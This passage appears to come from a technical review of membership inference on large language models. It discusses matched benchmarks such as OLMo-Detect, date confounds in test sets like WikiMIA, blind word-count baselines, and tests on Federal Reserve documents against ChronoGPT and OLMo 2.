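Deduplication can make a developer's held-out text differ slightly from the training text, so using it as the non-members can go wrong. Wang and colleagues consider two rare documents that are near-copies of each other. The developer's deduplication removes one if both land in the training portion, but both survive if they land in the held-out portion and a researcher compares that portion only with the training text. On some splits of this kind, a classifier that only counts words has told the two portions apart with an AUC of 0.86. Even so, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language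 Models?*, found nearly random results for most kinds of held-out text.

### OLMo-Detect

Instead of relying on shuffling, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, match the texts deliberately. Their benchmark uses OLMo 2, whose developer has published the text for pretraining, mid-training (the middle stage, on better text) and post-training. It covers nine kinds of text, among them web pages, academic papers, code, chat conversations and school maths problems. They built it as follows:

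1. They took possible non-members from the same sources as the training text, either from held-out files or from material the developer had not used. For example, OLMo 2's developer kept web pages with a quality score of at least 0.01811, so the benchmark takes non-members from just below that line and members from just above it.
2. They threw out any candidate non-member if 20% or more of its runs of 13 tokens appeared anywhere in the training text. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.31%.
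3. A search program chose members that matched the non-members in word frequencies, number of texts and total length, and also in date where dates were available. The academic papers in both groups, for instance, have an average date in mid-December 2022.
4. They tested the result with a blind baseline that counts words. Its AUC averaged 0.50 and stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text.

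They ran 15 unsupervised attacks, which need no labelled examples, on models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. These are the AUCs averaged over the four models:

| Score | Pretraining text | Mid-training text | Post-training text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
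| ReCaLL | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average of all attacks | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The best attack, zlib, is also one of the oldest and simplest. ReCaLL did worse than guessing because of its results on the maths problems, including an AUC of 0.10 on one set. A prefix of maths problems works as a set of solved examples, so it made the members easier to predict instead of harder.

Three supervised attacks, which are trained on texts labelled as members or non-members, did no better. The strongest reached 0.68 when trained on the same kind of text it was tested on, and 0.61 when trained on the other eight kinds. An auditor with labelled examples of code therefore can't expect them to help much with news.

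Mid-training text appears easiest to detect mainly because it includes GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The eight attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.88 on GSM8K and 0.90 on a version of it used in post-training, but 0.62 on web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. Without the purpose-built maths collections, the averages for the three training stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. Mathematical content alone doesn't explain the difference, since the average on forum posts about maths was only 0.61.

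Shi, Xiang and colleagues also doubt that repetition explains it. The web pages appeared in the training text nine times on average, and the post-training GSM8K texts only 1.25 times. However, each GSM8K text is a problem with worked examples placed in front, and the model had probably already been trained on the same problems during mid-training, which a count of whole texts would not show.

Larger models were easier to attack, mostly on the maths text. Zlib's overall AUC rose from 0.63 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest, but only from 0.57 to 0.61 on pretraining text. Two other model families trained on some of the same web text gave AUCs within 0.04 of those of comparable OLMo 2 models. On OLMo 3, the AUCs for GSM8K were between 0.95 and 1.00.

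The benchmark also has a deliberately mismatched version, with the same non-members but randomly chosen members. For web pages about maths, this moved the members' average date from 2019 back to 2011 and changed their vocabulary. On these pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for average loss and fell by 0.31 for zlib. The largest change for any attack was 0.42. A mismatch can therefore create a false signal or hide a real one.

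An AUC of 0.59 on pretraining text is still higher than the results from the shuffled splits. Repeated web pages may explain part of the gap. Differences between the seen and unseen texts that the matching missed may explain some of it too. For each kind of text, the benchmark has only 110 to 1,040 texts in each group, and a word-counting classifier can easily miss subtle differences in samples that small.

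### Attacks with many reference models

To test whether weak attacks explained the weak results, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. Members and non-members were random halves of the same web text. After a single pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 for a model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for one with 85 million, with no steady trend by model size. Doubling the reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing power would not have helped much.

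Very high scores were not reliable either. For a model with 140 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest. Of these, 713 were members and 287 were not. Picking at random would have given about 500 members, since half of all the candidates were members.

### Why one text leaves so little trace

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, directly measured the trace that training on a document leaves. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, but replaced a small part of the text with one document from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in a pair were matched on source, length and how hard they were for the model to predict, and a coin flip decided which one was used. They used the developer's model, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements,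 to see how well the model would have predicted each document without them.

When the researchers added documents the model had never seen to its training data once, training raised their average log-probability by 0.022 per token relative to the other document in each pair, which would move a text from −1.5 to about −1.478. The added document gained relative to the other in 85% of the pairs. But documents differ from one another by much more than this, so scores that use only the trained model barely separated seen from unseen documents. The AUC was 0.519 for average loss, 0.517 for zlib, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.559 for Min-K%++. With 4,832 pairs, the study was large enough to distinguish such values from chance, and they are compatible with what Wang and colleagues found.

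The size of the corpus is one reason the trace is so faint. OLMo 2's smallest model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, of which a 1,000-token article is one part in 4 billion. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained with the same inserted texts in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, the model with the larger corpus memorized less. Later training also overwrites what came before. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents that went in near the start kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of the stage. (They were still about as detectable as later documents, because the early updates to the parameters were larger.)

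Developers also make few passes over each text. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for one pass over a full dataset and another of the same design for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two. In a separate test, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Finally, unseen texts have a lot in common with seen ones. Duan and colleagues report that 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia articles also appear in the training text, as do 76.9% of those in held-out code. Training on texts about the same subject also makes an unseen text more predictable, even where the wording differs. When Banaei and colleagues added text to the training data, mostly from scientific papers, the papers they left out became more predictable by 0.042 per token. The papers they included became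 more predictable by a further 0.023. Training on other papers thus changed a paper's score more than training on the paper itself. The size of this effect reflects how many papers they added at once, but a real corpus may also contain thousands of documents on the same subject as the one under test.

### Which texts are easier to detect

Repetition in the training data makes the clearest difference to how well the scores work. *Hubble* inserted each text a random number of times, sometimes zero, and tested four simple scores on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. For book passages, biographies and exam questions, AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.58 with one copy, between 0.55 and 0.73 with four, between 0.72 and 0.94 with 16, and above 0.98 with 64. A widely syndicated news story may therefore be much easier to detect than an obscure report that appears in the corpus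 once.

Longer texts improve the scores up to a point. With the developer's model as the reference, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.587 from the first 16 tokens of scientific papers and 0.726 from the first 4,096. Using the rest of each paper added almost nothing. Extra tokens average out the noise from individual words, but they can't remove differences between papers in how much training affects their scores.

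Short texts can be easier to classify as seen or unseen than long ones if the auditor has a very good reference model. With that model, the AUC was 0.962 for posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, compared with 0.718 for full papers. Min-K%, which uses no reference model, scored only 0.513 on the posts. The posts are formulaic, so training affects them in a uniform way, but the change is detectable only with a close reference model.

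### What an auditor would see

At the low false positive rates that an auditor needs, the attacks caught these shares of members:

| Texts and score | AUC | False positive rate | Members caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of text, zlib (Shi, Xiang and colleagues) | 0.68 | 5% | 28% |
| Pretraining text only, zlib (Shi, Xiang and colleagues) | 0.59 | 5% | 13% |
| Documents added once, Min-K% (Banaei and colleagues) | 0.527 | 1% | 1.6% at most |
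| Documents added once, near-ideal reference model (Banaei and colleagues) | 0.767 | 1% | 3.8% |

The 28% overstates how well zlib detects most kinds of text. If the scores of members and non-members followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 would correspond to catching about 16% of members at that false positive rate. The published figure is higher because it averages results on maths problems, which zlib detects very well, with results on texts that it hardly detects.

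In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 documents were in the training text. At a false positive rate of 5%, zlib would flag about three of those ten and about 50 of the other 990, so only about one in 20 flagged documents would be a member. If the documents resembled ordinary pretraining text, zlib would flag one or two of the ten, with the same 50 or so false positives. At a false positive rate of 1%, the near-ideal reference model would flag about ten non-members and most likely none of the members.

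A flag is more likely to be correct when members are common. If 500 of the 1,000 documents were members, zlib would correctly flag 140 of them (28%) and falsely flag 25 non-members. But an auditor checking documents dated after a cutoff usually expects few members or none.

### Groups of documents

Averaging over many documents makes a faint signal much easier to see. Banaei and colleagues calculate that an auditor with their near-ideal reference model needs 13 matched pairs to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The auditor needs 14 pairs with a reference model that differs only in the order of its training data, and 87 with a copy of the model saved before mid-training, which anybody can download.

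Without a reference model, the groups have to be much larger. Min-K% has an AUC of 0.527, so if its scores follow bell curves, the same reliability would take roughly 1,300 documents in each of two unpaired groups. The average scores of members and non-members would differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A difference in subject or style could easily produce a gap that large, and adding documents would only make that gap look more certain.

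A good reference model does not remove this problem. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 scientific papers with Stack Exchange posts. They had added neither the papers nor the posts to the training text. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers.

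## The score gap across a cutoff and the effect of date alone

Scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts are so different that few auditors would compare their scores directly. Wikipedia articles from 2016 and 2023 look much more alike, and researchers have often compared those. If the older articles score higher, the usual explanation is that the model trained on them and not on the newer ones. This explanation has three premises:

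1. The model probably trained on the earlier documents.
2. It could not have trained on the later ones.
3. The two groups otherwise resemble each other, so without any training they would get about the same scores.

If all three are true, only training can explain a score gap, and the date at which the scores drop marks where training stopped.

The first premise is usually safe for a source like Wikipedia, which most developers use, and a few mistakes do little harm. If a tenth of the supposed members were missing from the training data, the gap would shrink by roughly a tenth. The second premise is safe for documents that appeared after the model's release, but less safe for those from the months between the reported cutoff and the release. The third premise concerns only the texts, so anyone can test it without access to the model. It has failed for nearly every published dataset that researchers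 have checked.

### Two uses of the same gap

Some researchers use the gap to validate an attack. They treat a document's date as a proxy for membership and take a high AUC as evidence that the attack detects membership. Others use the gap to check a cutoff. They assume that the attack works and take the gap as evidence that the model never trained on the later documents. *DatedGPT*, for example, takes a "clear reversal" in perplexity at each model's cutoff date as confirmation that the model's knowledge ends there.

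These two uses can easily become circular. If an attack mostly detects how old a text is, it will do well in a validation that uses old members and new non-members. It will also produce a score gap between documents from before and after a cutoff, and might do so even if the model had trained on both groups. Someone who wrongly accepts the third premise will therefore overrate the attack when validating it, and when checking a cutoff may clear a model that did train on the later documents.

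### Groups built from dates

The best-known test set of this kind is WikiMIA, which Shi and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Min-K%. Its non-members are 394 Wikipedia event pages from after January 1, 2023, and its members are 394 randomly selected event pages from before 2017. A program collected the pages and dropped those with little running text, such as timelines and lists. The set suits any model that trained on Wikipedia between those dates. Across five models, the mean AUC was 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for average loss.

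The events were chosen to make the second premise hold. A page created in 2023 about a medieval battle might repeat sentences from older pages, but a report of a race run in 2023 can't have existed in 2020. The paper calls such events "guaranteed not to be present" in the training data. But this choice weakens the third premise, because pages about events in 2023 contain many names and dates from that year.

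*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), which still uses WikiMIA, describes the earlier articles more cautiously as "plausible members" but the later ones as "necessarily absent". "Necessarily" is a little strong for two of the models it tests. Falcon-7B's developer trained it in March 2023, after the first non-members could have appeared. Meta released LLaMA 2 in July 2023 with a reported cutoff of September 2022. The later pages are absent from each model's training data only if its developer stopped collecting text when it was supposed to.

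As newer models came out, *MIA-Tuner* (2024) moved the start date for non-members to March 1, 2024, and kept the members from before 2017. This restored the second premise for those models but left more than seven years between the two groups. Hallinan and colleagues, who used the updated set, warned that it probably has the same date problem as the original. WikiMIA is still in use. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) tests a new attack on it, on a similar set of Stack Exchange posts, and on a third set whose non-members come from held-out text.

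Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, built their groups from whole documents. Their target was OpenLLaMA, an open copy of Meta's LLaMA with public training data, so they could confirm that the non-members were absent. They used two sources:

- **Books.** The members came from a collection of 28,752 English books on Project Gutenberg, a volunteer project that puts out-of-copyright books online. The non-members came from 9,542 books that volunteers added after February 10, 2019, the latest release date in that collection.
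- **Scientific papers.** The members came from about 1.5 million papers that researchers had posted on the arXiv repository up to February 2023, the last month in the training data. The non-members came from about 155,000 papers posted from March 2023 onwards.

The two groups of books had different spreads of original publication dates, and the researchers recognized that a classifier might identify a book's era from its style. They therefore kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910, which made the two spreads nearly identical. They wrote that this made them confident that the classifier would focus on membership.

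For each document, they collected the probability that OpenLLaMA gave to every token, adjusted it for how common the token was, and summarized the results in a histogram with 1,000 bins. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate the members' histograms from the non-members'. They used 1,600 documents for training and 400 others for testing, and repeated this five times with different divisions. The AUC was 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers. Older scores such as average loss and zlib, adapted to whole documents, reached at most 0.56 for books and 0.57 for papers.

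A classifier trained this way learns anything in the histograms that separates the groups, whether or not it relates to the language model's training. The AUCs were about the same for OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which should perhaps have raised suspicion, because larger models usually memorize more. Meeus, Jain and colleagues concluded that even smaller models were at risk. But model size would also matter little if the classifier was mainly detecting differences between the texts. They later added a note to the preprint that the high performance might come from differences between the two groups of documents and not from memorization.

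### Unseen documents from the same period and from later

A direct test of the third premise needs two groups of non-members, one from the same period as the members and one from a later period. If the premise is true, an attack should separate the members from both groups about equally well.

In 2024, Duan and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models, whose training text is the Pile, a public collection from 2020. The members were Wikipedia articles in the Pile, all from before March 2020. One group of non-members came from the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles, and the other from articles created between August 2023 and January 2024. These were the AUCs for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters:

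| Score | Non-members from the same period | Later non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model had trained on neither group of non-members, so training can't explain why the later group was so much easier to separate from members. Min-K% was nearly useless on the earlier group but scored 0.719 on the later one, almost exactly its average on WikiMIA.

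The reference-model score, which is supposed to correct for difficulty, rose the most. The reference was a StableLM model, and Duan and colleagues suggest that it had trained on more recent text than Pythia, including Wikipedia articles from as late as March 2023. It could therefore predict text about recent subjects better than Pythia could, so subtracting its loss did not remove the difficulty Pythia had with new articles. A reference model trained on more recent text than the target model can thus make the date confound worse.

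Duan and colleagues attributed much of the difference to n-gram overlap, the share of a text's seven-word runs that also appear in the Pile. This overlap averaged 32.5% or 39.3% (the paper gives both figures) for the held-out Wikipedia articles and 13.9% for the later ones. Among texts a model has never trained on, those that share fewer phrases with the training data are harder to predict.

In another experiment, they lowered the overlap without changing the period by selecting only documents with at most 20% overlap from the Pile's held-out text. The AUC of average loss rose from 0.516 to 0.666 for Wikipedia, from 0.527 to 0.787 for arXiv papers, and from 0.506 to 0.780 for medical papers. Choosing unusual articles raised the Wikipedia figure almost as much as choosing articles from three years later. This shows that low overlap can accompany a large gap even when no cutoff is involved,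 although documents with so little overlap may also be unusual in other ways.

Overlap explains only part of the score gap. Duan and colleagues also compared arXiv papers in the Pile, which stop at July 2020, with papers from seven later months. The AUC rose from 0.723 for papers from August 2020 to 0.795 for papers from June 2023, but average overlap fell only from 22.7% to 20.5%. They suggest that the rest of the rise may come from changes in popular research topics and from details that reveal when a paper was written, such as dates, references and new terms.

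Held-out papers from the Pile had an overlap of 39.3%, but papers from August 2020, the month after the Pile's cutoff, had only 22.7%. Language can't change enough in a month to explain that gap. One likely reason is that the Pile's papers go back many years, so a paper from August 2020 is much newer than a typical paper in the Pile. Another may be that the researchers downloaded the later papers through a different service from the one used for the Pile, though they believed that this made no difference to the text. In either case, an auditor would see a sharp drop just after the cutoff that didn't depend on whether the model had trained on the individual papers.

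The choice of non-members also affects the threshold. Duan and colleagues set a threshold for average loss that mislabelled 1% of the later Wikipedia articles as members. When they applied it to non-member articles from the same period as the members, it mislabelled 9.8%. A threshold set to mislabel 5% of the later articles mislabelled 23.8% of the older ones. An auditor who used such a threshold to look for copyrighted books would wrongly accuse the developer of training on many old books.

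Duan and colleagues did not conclude that date alone explains the earlier published results. They could not exactly repeat the tests that produced those results, because some of the documents or collection methods were unavailable and Meta had not released LLaMA's training data.

### Classifiers that never query the model

Blind baselines avoid this difficulty because they need only the texts. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried them on eight published test sets. Their first program for WikiMIA found all the dates in a text and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of the members, while the best published attack, Min-K%++, had identified 43.2%. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs, on 80% of the texts.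 On the remaining 20%, it identified 94.7% of the members.

Some of their rules were even simpler. For a set of arXiv papers like the one Meeus, Jain and colleagues had used, they guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. This rule caught 10.6% of the members with no false positives. The attack that used OpenLLaMA had caught 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%.

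In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) did a similar check, using the same method on each set. They trained a random forest of 500 very shallow trees using only the counts of words that appeared in at least 5% of the documents. They trained it on 80% of each set, tested it on the rest, and repeated this five times. The next table compares its AUCs with the best results from attacks that did query a model, as the two 2024 papers report them. BookMIA is the set of memorized and newly published books that Shi and colleagues used to choose their threshold for GPT-3.

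| Test set | Attack that queries the model | Bag of words | Some of the most useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.84 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA | 0.88 | 0.94 | parts of "didn't" and "wasn't" |
| Project Gutenberg, whole books | 0.86 | 0.997 | "ebook", "online" |
| arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, "prove" |

Even ReCaLL, with its average of about 0.90 on WikiMIA, did worse than counting words.

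The Project Gutenberg result is the most instructive because Meeus, Jain and colleagues had carefully matched the books by publication year, yet differences linked to the date each book was put online remained. Volunteers had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of each file over the years, and the classifier detected these changes. When Meeus, Shilov and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. The words that helped the classifier now included old spellings such as "mediæval" and racist terms, both of which were rarer in the recently added books.

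Removing explicit dates helps more but does not fully solve the problem. The bag-of-words AUC was 0.60 on a set of arXiv abstracts, which seldom mention a year, and 0.61 on the Stack Exchange posts. For the abstracts, "training" and "github" were among the most useful words. Both AUCs are modest but higher than most attacks achieve on ordinary pretraining text when members and non-members are alike.

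Members and non-members also differ somewhat when their dates are close together. Das and colleagues examined a set of arXiv papers with members from February 2023 and non-members from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a label from the template of a computer vision conference whose submission deadline was March 8. Members were harder to recognize. A rule based on single words caught 2.7% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.5% caught by the best attack. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues propose regression discontinuity, a more formal way of comparing documents close to a cutoff.

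On random splits of the Pile, a word-counting classifier found little or no difference, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. But when Meeus, Shilov and colleagues ran it on sets from which Duan and colleagues had removed texts that overlapped heavily with the training data, it reached 0.58 for Wikipedia, 0.73 for arXiv and 0.78 for medical papers. The filtering had changed the vocabulary of the remaining texts. A fair test therefore needs a blind AUC near 0.5, like the one Shi, Xiang and colleagues reached by matching their groups, but such an AUC does not prove that the test is fair.

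Das and colleagues' conclusion that the published attacks do "worse than chance" is slightly unfair. Their bag-of-words classifiers learned from labelled examples in the same test set, while Min-K% and average loss had none. Some of the margins are also tiny. On Duan and colleagues' later Wikipedia articles, for example, the blind AUC was 0.799 and the best attack's was 0.796. When a blind baseline beats an attack, the attack's score is not evidence that it works, because somebody could get the same score without detecting any training. But this does not show that the attack relies on dates, or that it detects no training at all.

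### Why newer text scores lower

In *Mind the Gap*, which predates most of these attacks, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how a document's age affects a model's predictions. They trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of text, one with text ending in September 2017 and the other with text running to the end of 2019. They then tested both on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019 that neither model had trained on, so any difference between the models had to come from the period their training text covered.

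The model with the older text did worse on all three collections:

| Test documents | Perplexity, text up to 2017 | Perplexity, text up to 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, first collection | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6.3% |
| News, second collection | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16.0% |
| arXiv abstracts | 23.07 | 21.38 | 7.9% |

The disadvantage grew as the test documents got newer. It was largest for the second news collection, where over a third of the newer model's training documents came from the two test years.

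These increases are equivalent to a fall in average log-probability of between 0.06 and 0.15 per word. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on a document once raised its average log-probability by 0.022 per token. The comparison is rough because the models were very different and a word is often more than one token, but it suggests that two years of missing news can lower a document's score by at least twice as much as training on the document would raise it.

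The loss in accuracy grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and was worse for politics and sport than for lifestyle. The older model did badly on names such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi". Its perplexity on newly common words was about 110, five times its overall figure. Perplexity was 695 on a new word's first appearance in a document and 76 on its second, provided the first was still within the model's context. The effect is worse in short excerpts, because most of the names in a 32-word passage are appearing for the first time.

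In the ten-token example, a single name has a large effect on the score. Text A had an average log-probability of −1.5, mostly because of two tokens in an unfamiliar name. If that name were replaced with one the model knows well, with each of its tokens at −0.5, the average would rise to −0.56 and the Min-20% score would rise from −5.2 to −1.25. If the model instead trained once on the original text, with the typical gain of 0.022 per token, the average would rise only to about −1.48. The version with the familiar name would therefore score far higher as a non-member than the version with the unfamiliar name would as a member. In a text ten times as long that mentions the name once, the unfamiliar name would still lower the average by 0.094, about four times as much as one round of training would raise it.

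Real documents from after a cutoff contain several such tokens. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) reprints some of WikiMIA's non-members. One begins with the 95th Academy Awards on March 12, 2023, another with the Tokyo Marathon on March 5, 2023, and a third with an unidentified flying object over Montana on February 11, 2023. Training text that ends in 2020 seldom mentions 2023 as the year of a past event. In the Academy Awards and marathon examples, much of the other wording follows a formula that Wikipedia repeats every year, so the date and the new names account for a large share of the surprisal.

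This effect is difficult to remove by choosing documents more carefully. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that even a single source may cover different subjects at different times, which makes it nearly impossible to separate changes in language from changes in subject. A newspaper's articles from 2019 and 2020 differ in style, but also in subject, because many of the later ones are about the pandemic.

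### What telling old text from new is good for

Detecting the age of a text can be useful in itself. Duan and colleagues call separating members from later non-members "a realistic inference game with practical implications", although it is a different task from ordinary membership inference. Somebody who wants to know roughly when a model's information ends may not care whether a low score comes from missing documents or from missing news. The experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues supports this use, because the model trained on text up to 2019 predicted unseen documents from those years better. A model's scores therefore contain information about the period it was trained on. If a model assigned low probability to every name that became famous after 2020, it would be unlikely that its developer had trained it on large amounts of news from 2022.

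Lazaridou and colleagues always compared the older model's perplexity with the second model's perplexity on the same month's documents. They did not rely on the older model's perplexity alone because some months had longer documents, which raised perplexity for reasons unrelated to the cutoff.

A model that generally lacks recent news may still have trained on a particular later document. Suppose, as before, that ten of 1,000 documents dated after a cutoff are in the training text. If each gained 0.022 from training, the group's average would rise by 0.0002. The effect of date is hundreds of times larger, so the gap would look the same with or without the leak. A large leak would be easier to notice, but a single article that reports the outcome can spoil a forecasting study.

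The score of an individual document is not much more informative. It should be compared with the scores of members of the same age, because a later document that the model trained on would still have new names and dates and so would not score like an article from 2019. Suppose a later document has an estimated 1% chance of being a member, and its Min-K% score is one standard deviation below the average for unseen documents of the same date. Suppose also that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Banaei and colleagues' AUC of 0.527 for documents added once is a better guide to how members of the same age score, and it lowers the chance only to about 0.9%. An auditor who instead learned how members score from Duan and colleagues' older Wikipedia articles, where the AUC was 0.719, would lower it to about 0.3% and treat the score as fairly strong evidence against membership.

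High scores can be misleading too. Duan and colleagues note that a recently created Wikipedia article is not necessarily about a recent subject. An article created in late 2023 about a medieval battle contains few new names and may share many phrases with older pages. It could easily score above a 2019 news report that the model did train on, and an auditor might then wrongly report a leak.

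## Score gaps in models with known cutoffs or searchable training text

An auditor who raises this kind of false alarm rarely finds out, because the developer keeps the training text private. Two studies from 2026 tested membership scores in cases where the researchers partly knew whether the model had seen the documents. *Reading or Remembering?* scored central bank documents on date-limited models, then on an open model with a searchable training corpus. Roy and colleagues scored dated prompts about shares on seven models that they took to have different cutoffs.

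### Federal Reserve documents on date-limited models

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, issues a statement after each meeting and publishes the minutes about three weeks later. *Reading or Remembering?* uses 221 statements and 208 sets of minutes from February 2000 to January 2026, in excerpts of at most 5,000 characters. In its main test, the study asks models about past economic growth, giving them only a date. It also computes three membership scores for each document: average log-probability, Min-K% and Min-K%++.

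The date-limited models are from the ChronoGPT family, which has about 1.55 billion parameters and a separate checkpoint, or saved version, for text up to the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. The experiment uses four of these checkpoints. Documents released after a checkpoint's cutoff are certain non-members, but earlier documents are only possible members because nobody knows which of them ChronoGPT's developers included.

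If the scores worked as a check on the cutoff, the earlier documents would tend to score higher and the AUC would be above 0.5. These are the results for all 429 documents, and for only those within two years of the cutoff:

| Cutoff (end of year) | Documents compared | Average log-probability | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | All | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 2015 | All | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
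| 2019 | All | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 2024 | All | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2011 | 65 near the cutoff | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 2015 | 64 near the cutoff | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2019 | 66 near the cutoff | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 50 near the cutoff | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

An AUC of 0.16 means that in 84% of pairs, the document from after the cutoff scored higher than the one from before it. Someone who took these scores at face value would conclude that the 2011 checkpoint had trained on the documents from 2012 onwards but not on the earlier ones.

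The study attributes this to changes in the Fed's language over the decades. Newer Wikipedia articles were harder to predict in Duan and colleagues' tests, but Fed statements name few people and reuse many of their sentences. They are also much longer than they were in 2000, and a longer text gives the model more context for each token. Either difference could make a recent document easier to predict for a model that has never seen it, though the study does not measure them separately. The date confound can therefore raise or lower the scores of newer text, so an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that newer text always scores lower.

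The result also depends heavily on the choice of score. For the 2011 checkpoint and the same 429 documents, Min-K%++ gives 0.60. An auditor who computed only that score would have reported weak support for the cutoff, while one who computed only average log-probability would have reported a large leak.

Restricting the comparison to two years either side of the cutoff reduces the effect of slow changes in language, but leaves only about 65 documents. With that many, the AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.07 if the documents are independent. The real error is probably larger, because the documents copy sentences from one another. The Min-K% AUCs of 0.64 and 0.60 are therefore weak evidence.

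The 0.26 for the 2019 checkpoint is harder to explain by chance. Documents from 2020 and 2021, which this checkpoint can't have seen, mostly scored above those from 2018 and 2019. One possible reason is that the Fed cut interest rates to almost zero in March 2020 and reused some of its wording from 2008 to 2015, when rates were last that low. The checkpoint may have been trained on the older wording.

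The 2024 checkpoint is the only one for which all three scores agree near the cutoff, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.77. This apparent success rests on few documents from after the cutoff. Because the documents end in January 2026, only about 18 of these 50 come from after the cutoff, and they cover about nine meetings. No one knows how many of the other 32 were in the training data. A model trained on none of them might produce the same gap if the Fed wrote about less familiar subjects in 2025.

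### Searching OLMo 2's training text

The text from the first stage of OLMo 2's pretraining is public and indexed, so the researchers could search it for each Fed document instead of guessing from the document's date whether it was included. They searched for exact runs of 14 words, up to three per document.

Because the Fed repeats itself so much, they used only runs that appeared in no earlier Fed document. Of the 429 documents, 416 contained at least one suitable run.

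The search found 68% of the Fed documents released up to 2021 and none of those released from 2023 onwards. The latest one it found was the statement of November 2, 2022. The developer's model card gives a cutoff of December 2023, about a year after the Fed text stopped. An auditor who relied on the model card would have counted all the Fed's 2023 documents as likely members.

The web pages that OLMo 2's developer used probably explain the missing year. Most came from a collection described in *DataComp-LM* (2024), which was built from 2013–2022 data in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its builders left out 2023 to avoid large amounts of text written by language models and to reserve some data for future use. The date on the model card could still be right if the corpus includes a newer source, but that source apparently contained no exact text from Fed documents.

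The counts measure exposure to exact wording, so they include quotations in newspapers but miss reworded copies. The search also covered only the first stage of pretraining, while the researchers scored versions of OLMo 2 that had gone through later stages. A document missing from the index could have entered the training data in those stages.

With these counts as labels, the scores initially seem to detect membership. Min-K% separated documents the search had found from those it had not with an AUC of 0.77 for both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, far above what it usually achieves on ordinary pretraining text. The labels don't use dates directly.

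But statements were much more likely than minutes to be in the corpus. For the period up to 2022, the search found 183 of 189 statements and only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. Min-K% scores also separate statements from minutes, with an AUC of 0.83 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Statements are more formulaic than minutes, so they would probably score higher even if the model had trained on neither.

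A blind baseline that labels every statement as in the corpus and all minutes as absent, without consulting the model, would have an AUC of about 0.78, slightly more than Min-K% achieved. About 73% of the documents that the search found were statements, compared with roughly one in six of those it did not find.

The researchers then compared only documents of the same type from the same year, and the AUC fell to 0.54 (p = 0.215). If Min-K% were unrelated to whether a document was in the corpus, an AUC at least this high would occur by chance about one time in five.

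This comparison removes the two known confounds but discards most of the data. The search missed only six statements from before 2023, so nearly all the remaining comparisons are between minutes. In an average year, about three sets of minutes were in the corpus and five were not. With numbers this small, the standard error is about 0.05, so the true AUC could plausibly be between 0.44 and 0.64. The Fed result is compatible with no signal, or with one as weak as the average of 0.57 for Min-K% on OLMo 2's pretraining text in Shi, Xiang and colleagues' matched tests.

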